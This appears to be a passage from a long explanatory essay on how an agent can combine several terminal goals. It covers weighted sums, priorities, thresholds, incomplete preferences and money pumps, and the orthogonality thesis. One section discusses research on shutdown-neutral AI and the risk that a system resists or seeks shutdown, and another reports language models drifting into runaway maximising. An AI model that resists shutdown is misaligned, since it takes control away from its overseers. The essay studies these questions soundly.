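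Shakerinava and colleagues find a similar contrast for agents that act over many steps. The best plans under strict priority keep many of the desirable properties of the best plans for a single reward, while the best plans under a constraint do not. Skalse and colleagues add that a designer can put safety first without knowing how much safety is attainable, whereas setting a threshold requires a guess. Thresholds can also make agents harder to train. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods for combining thresholds with priorities sometimes produced agents that couldn't reach their goal.

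### Options that no weights can pick

Suppose the machine scores each goal separately and has three options, with the paperclip score first: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Many people would choose (4, 4), but it never has the highest weighted sum. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the options score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. At least one weight is a half or more, so one of the first two options always scores at least 5.

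Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0 and 16, so a machine that maximises the product chooses (4, 4). A machine that maximises the lower of the two scores also chooses (4, 4), because the lower scores are 0, 0 and 4.

Neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) is at least as good as (4, 4) on both goals, so engineers call (4, 4) efficient. But no weighted sum of the two goals would select it, because it falls short of the straight line between the other two options, which passes through (5, 5). *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes an interface for problems with several objectives, uses the standard term "unsupported" for such an efficient option.

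The same thing happens when there are many options along a curve. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), one test curve has an inward dent. As the weights changed, the weighted sum jumped from one end of the curve to the other, while other rules could select points in between. A theorem cited in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) guarantees that weights can reach every efficient option if the set of attainable scores, together with everything worse, has no such dents. This condition often fails in practice, including in topology optimization, which deals with how to distribute material in a structure. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore warns against using weighted sums without knowing the shape of the curve.

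A worst-case rule can also multiply each goal's loss by a weight and then minimize the largest result. According to *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023), varying the weights can reach the whole curve, including its dents.

An agent can choose (4, 4) and still maximize expected utility, for example if its utility is the sum of the square roots of its scores. Each extreme option is then worth about 3.2, and (4, 4) is worth 4. Weighted sums of the original scores don't select the compromise because they count the tenth point on a goal as much as the first.

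### Products and lowest scores

The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining between two people. For each possible agreement, we work out how much each person would gain compared with having no agreement, and multiply the two gains. The solution is the agreement with the largest product.

An advantage of using the rule for goals is that units don't matter. Counting stamps in sheets of ten divides every product by ten, which leaves the options in the same order. But the starting point of each scale does matter. If the machine already owns ten stamps and we include them, the options become (10, 10), (0, 20) and (4, 14). The products are 100, 0 and 56, so the machine now chooses the first option. In bargaining, the natural zero is what each party would get if the talks broke down. There are no talks between a single agent's goals, so somebody has to decide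 what counts as zero.

The product rule also fails if one goal scores zero whatever the agent does, because every option then has a product of zero. It doesn't work with negative scores either, because −3 times −3 is 9, so an option that scores −3 on both goals would tie with one that scores 3 on both.

Maximising the lowest score works with negative scores, but every option still ties if one goal always scores zero and the other never scores less. The agent also needs a common scale to tell which goal is doing worse. Because the rule considers only the lower score, it in effect gives strict priority to whichever goal has that score. A machine using it would prefer (4.1, 4.1) to (4, 1,000).

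### Tossing a coin instead

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the machine doesn't need (4, 4). It could toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives each goal an expected score of 5. Whether this is better depends on the rule, and on whether the machine applies the rule before or after averaging over the coin's two results:

| Rule | (4, 4) | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 10 |
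| Product, then average | 16 | 0 |
| Average, then product | 16 | 25 |
| Lowest, then average | 4 | 0 |
| Average, then lowest | 4 | 5 |

The reply succeeds if each goal's score measures how good a gamble is for that goal, and if the agent doesn't care whether its successes on the two goals come together or separately. The coin toss is then better for both goals, so choosing (4, 4) makes the agent worse off by its own standards.

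The argument for tossing a coin between the goals fails if the scores are only amounts and each extra unit matters less than the last. If each goal's utility is the square root of its score, a certain score of four gives each goal a utility of 2, while an even chance of ten or zero gives each an expected utility of only about 1.6. The argument also fails if the agent wants success on both goals together. If the agent's utility is the product of the two scores, the toss always yields zero utility because one goal always scores zero.

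An agent that averages first and then multiplies prefers the toss, but it may not accept the result. If the coin lands on (10, 0), the product is zero, and the agent will want to switch to (4, 4) if that is still available. The agent also violates the independence axiom, because it ranks both possible results of the toss below (4, 4) but ranks the toss itself above (4, 4).

The difference also matters for thresholds. A commenter suggested to Armstrong that an agent that wanted enough of several things might be safer, because maximising one could ruin its chances with the others. Armstrong answered that two targets can be reduced to one by subtracting each goal's target from its score and taking the lower result. But this changes the rule. If the rule requires an expected score above 3 on each goal, the coin toss passes, since each expected score is 5. It fails Armstrong's version because,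 whichever way the coin lands, one goal is 3 below its target.

If the same choice comes up repeatedly, the machine can alternate instead of flipping a coin. Over ten days, it could choose (10, 0) on five days and (0, 10) on the other five, and finish with 50 on each goal instead of the 40 it would get by compromising every day. This works for things it can stockpile, but not for things that are needed at the same time. A hospital that employed only surgeons one month and only anaesthetists the next would do very little surgery, because an operation usually needs both.

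### Do competing goals restrain each other?

The psychologist Mark Muraven argues in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) that conflict between goals could make machines safer. He says that people have many independent goals, and that competition between them stops people from taking any one to extremes. For example, someone enjoying an evening with friends will eventually want to do something else. He recommends building machines the same way, so that no single goal can take over and a mistake in one goal does less damage. He admits that such a machine would be easily distracted and less efficient, and that it might undo for one goal what it had just done for another, or be paralysed by a conflict. He reports no experiments with machines.

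Whether the goals limit each other depends on how they are combined. The machine that maximises 2*p* + *s* turns all 100 units of material into paperclips, so its stamp goal does not limit paperclip production. Under strict priority, the stamp goal only breaks ties. A threshold stops paperclip production at 30 but sets no limit on stamps. The machine that maximises 2√*p* + √*s* balances the goals by making 80 paperclips and 20 stamps, because each additional paperclip or stamp adds less value than the one before.

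Muraven's claim about mistakes also holds only for some rules. Suppose an engineer accidentally makes stamps count for ten times as much as they should. The machine that uses a plain sum switches from 100 paperclips to 100 stamps. The machine that adds square roots goes from 80 paperclips and 20 stamps to about 4 and 96, so even diminishing returns give little protection. A machine that maximises the product makes 50 of each with or without the mistake. But if the mistake made one goal impossible, so that it always scored zero, the product would be zero for every option and the machine would have no basis for choosing between them.

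Muraven wants his machines to tire of a goal after pursuing it for a while, as people do, rather than simply maximise a formula. That would interrupt even the machine that uses a plain sum. But the restraint would then come from fatigue, which is a defect by the standard of 2*p* + *s*, so a machine that could edit its own code would have a reason to remove it. Muraven expects that removing a goal after training would make the whole system fail, but he doesn't test this. He also allows for some "sacrosanct" goals that override all others, which brings back the problems of strict priority. He notes, for example, that a machine trained too firmly never to hurt anyone might be unable to give an injection.

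An agent whose two goals restrain each other may still use every resource it can get. The balanced machine uses all 100 units and would use a million more if it had them. A person who needed that material for something else would be no better off than if the machine's only goal were to make paperclips.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep several objectives in balance over a long series of steps. Some tasks required the model to keep quantities near a target, and others had open-ended objectives with diminishing returns. The models understood the objectives and often behaved sensibly for many steps, but then drifted into ignoring the targets or maximising one objective at the expense of the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models weren't simply confused, because the failures consistently looked like runaway maximising. The objectives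 came from the task, so the experiments didn't test competing terminal goals. They do give some evidence that a model can understand that it should balance its objectives and still fail to do so.

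## Goals that are left unranked

An agent might have no weights, priorities or thresholds to settle conflicts between its goals. Suppose the paperclip-and-stamp machine prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good for both goals and better for at least one. It prefers ten paperclips and five stamps to ten paperclips and four stamps. It has no preference between ten paperclips and ten stamps, because each option is better for one goal and worse for the other. The machine leaves them unranked, so its preferences violate the completeness axiom.

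Leaving the goals unranked might appeal to a designer who doesn't know how many stamps should make up for a lost paperclip. But the agent still has to do something when someone offers it a choice between ten paperclips and ten stamps. People disagree about whether it can make many such choices without wasting things it wants.

### Unranked or equally good?

The machine might take the paperclips on some days and the stamps on others, and so might an agent that found them equally good. We can tell the two apart by slightly improving one option. An agent that found ten paperclips and ten stamps equally good would prefer eleven paperclips to ten stamps. The machine would still have no preference, because the extra paperclip does nothing for its stamp goal. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang made this small-improvement test well known.

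The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a more familiar example in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. An extra dollar would settle the choice between two pots of ten dollar bills, because the pots are equally good.

Unranked options also differ from options that an agent hasn't yet compared. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that a calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum when needed. Similarly, an agent can have complete preferences without having thought about every pair of options. Its preferences have a gap only if it would still not rank two options after comparing them.

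The gaps in the machine's ranking are very wide, since it leaves even a million paperclips unranked against a single stamp. Another machine might have narrower gaps. It might treat a paperclip as worth between half a stamp and two stamps, and prefer one option to another only if it came out better at every rate in that range. Ten paperclips would then be worth between five and twenty stamps, so the second machine would prefer them to four stamps, prefer 21 stamps to them, and leave them unranked against ten stamps.

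*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes such preferences more generally. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, we need a set of expected-utility functions, rather than just one, to represent the agent's preferences.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it could have kept by not trading. Suppose the machine has ten paperclips and a trader offers it ten stamps for them. The machine might accept, since the trade doesn't go against its preferences. The trader then offers nine paperclips for the ten stamps, and the machine might accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with nine paperclips instead of ten, which is worse by its own standards.

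The best-known money pumps exploit agents with cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's example, a new professor prefers the first of three contracts to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor is $60 poorer and has the original contract. Each swap gave the professor a contract they preferred. The machine with incomplete preferences has no such reason to accept either trade, so the trader can't count on exploiting it, but its preferences give it no reason to refuse either.

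### A committee whose members have vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not be exploitable. He describes an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. If it has a pizza with only one of the toppings, it refuses to swap it for a pizza with only the other.

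Wentworth models this agent as a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. He argues that such committees can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Some preferences need a committee with more than two members.

The paperclip-and-stamp machine can work like this, with one member for each goal. The paperclip member vetoes the swap of ten paperclips for ten stamps, so the pump never starts. The veto needs no memory or foresight, because the members only compare what the machine has with what the trader is offering.

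An agent with unranked goals needs a starting point. One commenter asked what the pizza agent would choose if it had neither topping, and Wentworth replied that its preferences don't determine this. The choice depends on the agent's internal structure. Two machines with the same goals could therefore defend different things because one happened to start with paperclips and the other with stamps.

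Wentworth left open how such a committee should deal with uncertainty. Suppose the machine can have one of two boxes, and a coin toss will decide what is in them:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 11 paperclips | 1 paperclip and 10 stamps |
| Second box | 10 stamps | 10 paperclips |

If the members vote before the toss, based on expected amounts, they choose the first box. It contains an average of six paperclips and five stamps, while the second contains five of each. But if they compare the boxes' contents after the toss, the stamp member objects to the first box if the coin lands heads, and the paperclip member objects to it if the coin lands tails.

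Each way of voting has a principle behind it, and Francis and Gustafsson discuss both in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Stochastic Dominance requires the machine to prefer the first box because it offers the same chances of better outcomes, with eleven paperclips instead of ten, and ten stamps and a paperclip instead of ten stamps alone. Statewise Maximality allows the machine not to rank the second box lower, because however the coin lands, the machine won't prefer the contents of the first box to those of the second. An agent with gaps in its ranking has to decide which principle to follow, a conflict that never arises for an agent whose ranking is complete and transitive.

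### Refusing anything worse than what it turned down

Thornley checked the "coherence theorems" and concluded that none of them shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. People writing about AI risk had cited the theorems for years to support this claim about agents.

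Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, apply to an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since the older theorems are real theorems about kinds of coherence. But whatever we call them, those that assume completeness can't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences will do worse. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth 2024) later offered a theorem for a world without chance, in which an agent's values concern only the state of the world at some final time. Because it leaves out gambles, it can't show by itself how an agent must rank them.

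Thornley also proposed a policy that lets the agent escape the pump, which is never to choose anything it likes less than an option it previously turned down. The machine can swap ten paperclips for ten stamps, but it must then refuse nine paperclips, because it has turned down ten. Refusing them doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't rank nine paperclips against ten stamps.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. The agent also has to remember what it has turned down. Without foresight, a machine might give up ten paperclips and then find that it can have only nine or eight, both of which the policy forbids. Thornley argues that a machine that saw this coming would have kept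 the ten.

An agent with incomplete preferences can still end up worse off if it doesn't know what offers are coming. But that can also happen to an agent with complete preferences, so the problem isn't specific to incomplete ones.

### What the committee could gain from a contract

The vetoes that stop the money pump also stop the same trades in reverse. Suppose the machine has nine paperclips and could swap them for ten stamps, then swap the stamps for ten paperclips. It would end up with one more paperclip, but the paperclip member vetoes the first swap.

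Wentworth came to think his 2019 argument was wrong for this reason. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee would gain by signing a contract before any offers arrive. The paperclip member could agree to let the machine trade nine paperclips for ten stamps, and the stamp member could agree to let it trade ten stamps for ten paperclips. The machine would then rank ten paperclips first, ten stamps second and nine paperclips third. The original pump would still fail, because nobody has agreed to trade ten paperclips for ten stamps.

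This contract could be unfair to the stamp member if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose the machine will get at most one offer, with a 20% chance of having nine paperclips and being offered ten stamps, and a 40% chance of having ten stamps and being offered ten paperclips. If the members always allowed both swaps, the chance of ending up with ten stamps would fall from 40% to 20%. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise whether swaps are allowed.

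When the members sign the contract, they toss a coin to decide whether the stamp member gives up its veto. The chance of ending up with ten stamps stays at 40%, but the 20% chance of nine paperclips becomes a 20% chance of ten paperclips, so the paperclip member gains and the stamp member loses nothing. However the coin lands, a single utility function can now represent the machine's ranking of these three outcomes.

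Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents have an incentive to fill in gaps like these. They acknowledge that if the members disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find odds that suit them both. Their argument also assumes that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, an odd combination that makes more sense if a designer or a training process shapes the agent's preferences in advance. The contract also has to be binding, because the stamp member will want its veto back when the offer of paperclips arrives.

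Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that the missed gains come from how this committee chooses, not from the gaps themselves. The committee looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless offered something it prefers. A machine that planned ahead would swap nine paperclips for ten stamps without any contract, because it would see that the swap could lead to ten paperclips.

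Petersen proposes a rule for such planners, adapted from one in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent can follow any plan that is acceptable now, as long as it didn't prefer another plan that was available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even if its plans have uncertain results. If the agent keeps making new plans as it goes along, the proof also assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent reasons backwards from its final choices.

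### Do the gaps close anyway?

An agent could start with gaps in its preferences and gradually come to behave as if it had none, which Petersen calls "trammelling". Suppose the machine turns down ten paperclips in favour of ten stamps, and is then unexpectedly offered nine paperclips for the stamps. The rule makes it keep the stamps, although it doesn't prefer ten stamps to nine paperclips.

Petersen proves that this has limits. If an agent's preferences are transitive and nothing depends on chance, it can always choose freely among options that are unranked against each other, as long as it doesn't prefer anything else to any of them. A further result gives a minimum number of options that stay open this way, but it assumes that options fall into separate classes, with everything ranked inside a class and nothing ranked between classes. The paperclip-and-stamp machine doesn't fit that assumption,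 because it prefers ten of each to ten paperclips alone and to ten stamps alone, but leaves the last two unranked.

In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. He argued that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen's example is a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

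The mule's gap affects what the machine might do when it faces a new choice, but it matters less once the machine has settled on a plan for everything it expects to face. If the machine can have ten paperclips, eleven paperclips or ten stamps, it will take either the eleven paperclips or the stamps. An agent that found those two equally good would do the same. But if we then offer eleven paperclips, ten stamps or eleven stamps, that agent will always take the eleven stamps, while the machine might still take the paperclips.

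Wentworth and Petersen were interested in this because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. A system that found early and late shutdown equally good would start to resist or seek shutdown as soon as one became slightly better, but a system that left them unranked might not. Wentworth wanted to know whether a system would actually spend resources on getting someone to press the shutdown button, or on stopping them. If it did, it wouldn't help much that it could have chosen another plan. Petersen agreed that gaps alone aren't enough, and said that Thornley's proposal adds other requirements.

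### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson had already argued, before this exchange, that rational preferences must be complete. He accepts that the simple pump doesn't force the machine to do anything. But he argues that if accepting both swaps is irrational, accepting at least one of them must be irrational. It can't be the second, because the ten paperclips are gone by then and the machine has no preference between the remaining options. So it must be the first, whatever the machine does next. A rational machine therefore takes the precaution of never giving something up for a choice that might turn out worse and can't turn out better.

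This precaution stops the simple pump but makes a more complicated one possible. Suppose the machine has ten paperclips, and a trader makes up to four offers for them, stopping as soon as the machine accepts. The offers are nine paperclips, then eight paperclips, then ten stamps, then nine stamps. The machine knows this in advance and reasons backwards:

- At the fourth offer, nine stamps and ten paperclips are unranked, so it might accept or refuse.
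- At the third offer, refusing might leave it with nine stamps, which is worse than ten stamps, and can't lead to anything it prefers to ten stamps. So it would accept.
- At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between eight paperclips and ten stamps. These are unranked, so it might accept or refuse.
- At the first offer, refusing might leave it with eight paperclips, which is worse than nine, and can't lead to anything it prefers to nine. So it accepts.

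The machine gives away a paperclip, although it could have kept all ten by refusing every offer.

Thornley's policy would prevent this. A machine that had refused nine paperclips wouldn't accept eight, and one that had refused ten stamps wouldn't accept nine. If it refused the first offer, it would therefore end up with either ten stamps or ten paperclips.

So the disagreement is mainly about whether past offers can matter. Gustafsson assumes that which choices are rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. On this view, the offers it refused are like sunk costs. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about his argument against circular preferences, raises the same question by asking why an agent couldn't just look at all the trades together.

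Gustafsson considers several ways an agent might stick to a plan and rejects them all. He says an agent that follows its plan against its own preferences is irrational. If it has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation, there was something wrong with the original ones. And the mere fact that it once adopted a plan gives it no reason to carry on.

The first two objections don't apply to Thornley's policy, because it never requires the agent to act against its preferences or change them. The third is more serious, but it seems too demanding when options are unranked. The agent's preferences don't settle the choice, so something else has to. If the agent can decide by tossing a coin, it can surely decide by checking a list of the options it has refused, which, unlike the coin toss, protects it from the pump.

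Gustafsson could answer that the machine would still be *allowed* to ignore its list, which is enough for his argument. But he is asking what rationality requires, and he says that money-pump arguments aren't meant to show that violating the axioms is likely to have bad effects. Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will be like, and a system that reliably checks its list won't lose its paperclips, whether or not rationality requires it to check.

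Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that expected utility needs all assume completeness, but his arguments against circular preferences and for a weaker version of independence don't. So even if he is wrong about completeness, an agent with gaps in its preferences still has reason to avoid circular ones.

### The cost of having no exchange rate

Two terminal goals can therefore coexist in an agent that has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. The agent can still avoid the known money pumps, but only if it keeps track of the combined effect of its choices. Suppose the machine has plenty of paperclips and stamps and considers each deal separately. It trades three paperclips for one stamp in one deal and three stamps for one paperclip in another. Neither deal goes against its preferences, but together they leave it with two fewer paperclips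 and two fewer stamps.

To avoid this, the machine must take the first deal into account when considering the second. Having given three paperclips for a stamp, it can't give a stamp for only two paperclips, because it would end up one paperclip short with no extra stamps. It now has to trade as if a stamp were worth at least three paperclips. Later deals can narrow the range of possible rates further.

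A machine that makes many deals and wastes nothing may act as if it had an exchange rate between paperclips and stamps. That rate would depend on which deals it happened to accept first, not on how much it wanted either one. Another machine with the same goals could start with the opposite deal, and would then have to treat a paperclip as worth at least three stamps.

Some people in the debate conclude that it is simpler to build an equally capable agent with complete preferences. That is good advice for a designer who knows the rate at which the agent should trade one goal for another. A designer with only a rough idea could give the machine a range of rates. A machine with no rate at all has no reason to give up one paperclip for a million stamps. If its range were half a stamp to two stamps per paperclip, it would accept that trade and leave unranked only trades within the range.

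## Whether any set of goals can go with any level of capability

Bostrom's thesis pairs levels of capability with final goals. A machine that pursues both paperclips and stamps has two final goals, but if it has a rule for combining them, the goals and the rule together count as one final goal under the thesis. The same is true of a machine with fifty goals and a weight for each.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Orthogonality thesis* already states the thesis for "any list of ultimate goals". But a list doesn't include a rule for what to do when the goals conflict, and without one it is unclear what the agent is supposed to be good at.

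### What would count as doing well?

Suppose two machines start with the same material. One ends up with ten paperclips and five stamps, the other with five paperclips and ten stamps. If both want to maximise a score that gives two points for each paperclip and one for each stamp, the first has done better, by 25 points to 20. If neither has any way of weighing paperclips against stamps, we can't say which did better, only that both did better than a third machine that ended up with four of each.

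So an agent with unranked goals can be capable in the limited sense that it wastes nothing. A brilliant planner could have such goals, since it could keep track of the offers it had accepted and refused. But knowing that it was brilliant would help us less in predicting what it would do. We can expect a brilliant Clippy to make a great many paperclips, whereas we can expect a brilliant machine with no exchange rate between its products only to take any chance to have more of one without giving up any of the other.

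Some rules don't produce a ranking at all. Suppose a machine wants paperclips, stamps and badges, and compares options two at a time by giving each goal a vote. It can have one of three boxes:

| | Paperclips | Stamps | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second box | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third box | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first box beats the second on paperclips and badges, the second beats the third on paperclips and stamps, and the third beats the first on stamps and badges. The machine's preferences therefore form a cycle. The voting rule causes this, because weighting the same goals equally would make the three boxes tie.

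In the comments on Arbital's page about the thesis, a sceptic complained that supporters exclude circular preferences from the space of goals, and asked what else they might have to exclude. If "goals" just means whatever goals a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition. A supporter replied that the arguments that depend on the thesis still work if we consider only agents without circular preferences. That seems right, because we can describe this exception in advance. But the sceptic's objection would apply if supporters added an exception whenever somebody found a counterexample.

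### The weak form and the strong form

Arbital distinguishes two forms of the thesis. Both apply to tractable goals, meaning goals for which working out how to achieve them isn't hopelessly difficult. Under the weak form, each such goal has a possible agent that pursues it. Under the strong form, that agent also needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because the only difficulty in its thinking comes from the goal itself.

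The argument for both imagines aliens who pay us for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. A machine that wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without being paid. The argument extends easily to a goal set with a rule. If the aliens paid two million dollars per paperclip and one million per stamp, we could work out the most profitable mixture, and a machine could choose that mixture for its own sake.

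The strong form could still be false. Perhaps a machine could keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they were, and the blind spot also made it worse at planning. A person working for pay wouldn't need the blind spot. According to Arbital, it would also count against the thesis if an agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept pursuing its goal. So if balancing two goals took effort that a paid worker wouldn't need, the strong form would be false for that pair of goals, though the weak form might be true.

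Neither form of the thesis requires every design to suit every goal. Arbital mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Its design would be hard to adapt to care about diamonds in the world. The thesis also doesn't cover goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

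Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that the strong form of the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about equally good technology. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had understood the thesis to require that the gap in efficiency shrink to nothing as systems became more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if it required only 50% efficiency.

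Christiano suggested that large parts of a mind might not work well unless they reflected its goals. Agents with more complex goals would then need to do slightly more work. He didn't think a small loss would be a disaster. In his rough model of a race between two projects, the one that was 5% less productive would still win about 48% of the time.

### How large a goal set can a mind hold?

Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because they would need too much memory. The memory needed for a set of goals can depend more on how the goals are combined than on how many there are. A weighted sum of ten goals needs only ten weights. But if each goal has ten possible levels and the goals interact without any pattern, the machine would need a separate score for each of ten billion combinations.

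Bostrom adds that to have a set of motivations, an agent may need to integrate them into how it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A machine that stored the sentence "stamps are valuable" in a file it never read wouldn't want stamps. The machine that maximises 2*p* + *s* does want them, even when it makes none, because a better printing press would change what it did. If its processor were so slow that it could check only the paperclip score before each decision, it would behave like a machine that wanted only paperclips, whatever else was in its memory.

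These limits mostly rule out unintelligent agents with complex goals. Armstrong focuses on highly intelligent agents and defends a restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to function. For example, an agent can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is.

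Armstrong ignores low intelligence because we can always make an agent stupider. This needs a small qualification, given Bostrom's point about memory. We would have to make the agent worse at planning while leaving it enough memory and processing power for its goals.

To argue that the orthogonality thesis holds for agents that can exist in theory, Armstrong appeals to AIXI, an idealised design that maximises whatever reward signal we give it. No computer could run AIXI, but there are computable approximations. The argument works well for a set of goals, since we could give two units of reward for each paperclip and one for each stamp. Armstrong argues that anyone who denied that an efficient agent with this goal could exist would also have to say that a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years couldn't build one, which is hard to believe for paperclips and stamps.

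### Merging two agents

Armstrong also proposes combining agents with different goals into one algorithm, with some method for them to negotiate a joint objective. He expects "no drop in intelligence/efficiency", because committees of two can work very well towards their common goals, especially if disagreement carries an automatic penalty.

This is plausible for a paperclip maximiser and a stamp maximiser. Both want more material, better science and protection from thieves, so they would agree about most things until they had to divide what they had gathered. They also wouldn't need to guard their supplies from each other.

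Merging agents by weighting their goals works less well when the goals are directly opposed. Armstrong describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart one particular agent. Suppose we merge a paperclip maximiser with an anti-agent that wants as few paperclips as possible. If they have equal weight, the goals cancel and the merged agent doesn't care what happens. It could still predict and plan as well as ever, but it would have nothing to use that ability for. If the maximiser has weight 0.6 and the anti-agent 0.4, the merged agent makes the same choices as an ordinary paperclip maximiser, because the anti-agent's share only shrinks every score in the same proportion.

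Negotiation doesn't help here, because anything that pleases one side displeases the other equally. A penalty for disagreement might push them to agree to turn half of their material into paperclips, but a much simpler machine could do that. The prospects are better if the anti-agent also wants stamps, because the paperclip side could then offer it stamps in return for accepting some paperclips.

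Unranked goals cause a different problem. If the two sides had only vetoes, like the members of Wentworth's committee, the merged agent's goals would be unranked, and it could lose efficiency by turning down swaps that would later have gained it a paperclip without losing any stamps. Armstrong wants the negotiation to settle the goals' relative importance, which would rank them. So the claim that merging loses little efficiency depends on how the sides negotiate.

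Negotiation also gives us whatever exchange rate the two sides agree on, which might not be the one we wanted. Another of Armstrong's constructions avoids this problem. He notes that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and that the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. He imagines building the threatened person and the gunman into one AI. The "gunman" is a simple routine that measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there is none. It could just as well measure 2*p* + *s*, or 2√*p* + √*s*, so this method should work for any rule that a simple routine can calculate.

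We might object that the threatened part wants paperclips and stamps only as a means to survive. Armstrong answers by treating the whole system as the agent. He adds that a humanlike subagent would soon adopt the goals as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors.

### Easy goals that are hard together

A set of goals may be hard to pursue together even if each one is easy to pursue alone. The example below applies a known result in computer science. Bostrom, Armstrong and Arbital don't discuss it.

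Suppose a machine plans delivery routes with two goals, low price and speed. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, easily finds the cheapest route. It works outwards from the starting point and keeps only the cheapest way found to reach each town. The same method finds the fastest route if we replace prices with times. It also handles a weighted sum of the two. If an hour is worth £20, we add £20 for each hour of travel to the price of each road and run the algorithm once.

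But suppose the machine wants the cheapest route that takes no more than ten hours. Ashvinkumar (2026) explains in *A Deterministic Near-Linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Restricted Shortest Paths* that this problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing impractically fast as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

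The time limit makes the problem harder because the machine can no longer store just one route to each town. Suppose it can reach a town halfway along for £5 in six hours or for £8 in four. Without a time limit, it could discard the £8 route. With a limit of ten hours, it might need that route, because the rest of the journey might take five hours. The number of routes worth storing can double at each stage, so after fifty stages it could exceed a quadrillion.

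Adjusting the weights doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose there are only three routes:

| Route | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | £1 | 10 hours |
| Fast | £10 | 1 hour |
| Middle | £6 | 6 hours |

If the limit is seven hours, the middle route is the cheapest one allowed. But the slow and fast routes average £5.50 and 5.5 hours, so at least one of those two beats the middle route whatever weights we choose. The compromise of (4, 4) had the same problem, since no weights could select it.

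Ashvinkumar shows that a sum giving price and time suitable equal weights can find a route that costs at most about twice the best price and takes at most twice the time allowed. Changing the weights to get within about 10% of the best price weakens the guarantee on time, and the route might take eleven times as long as allowed.

His own method replaces the sum and does much better. He first guesses the best price and treats it as a second allowance. He then imagines a traveller carrying two clocks, one for money and one for time, each of which explodes at a random moment that on average falls when its allowance runs out. The simplest clocks work just like a sum. The traveller has about a 14% chance of surviving a route that uses exactly the full allowance of both money and time, and the same chance on one that uses twice one allowance and none of the other. If each clock has to tick twice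 before it explodes, its timing is less random, and the chance rises to about 16% on the first route and falls to about 9% on the second. With more ticks, the method can come as close as we like to the best price while overrunning the time limit by as small a percentage as we like. The work grows almost in proportion to the number of roads.

Older methods stay strictly within the limit and can get as close as we like to the best price, but they are slower. So a machine that only needs a route within 1% of the best price can plan its deliveries fairly easily.

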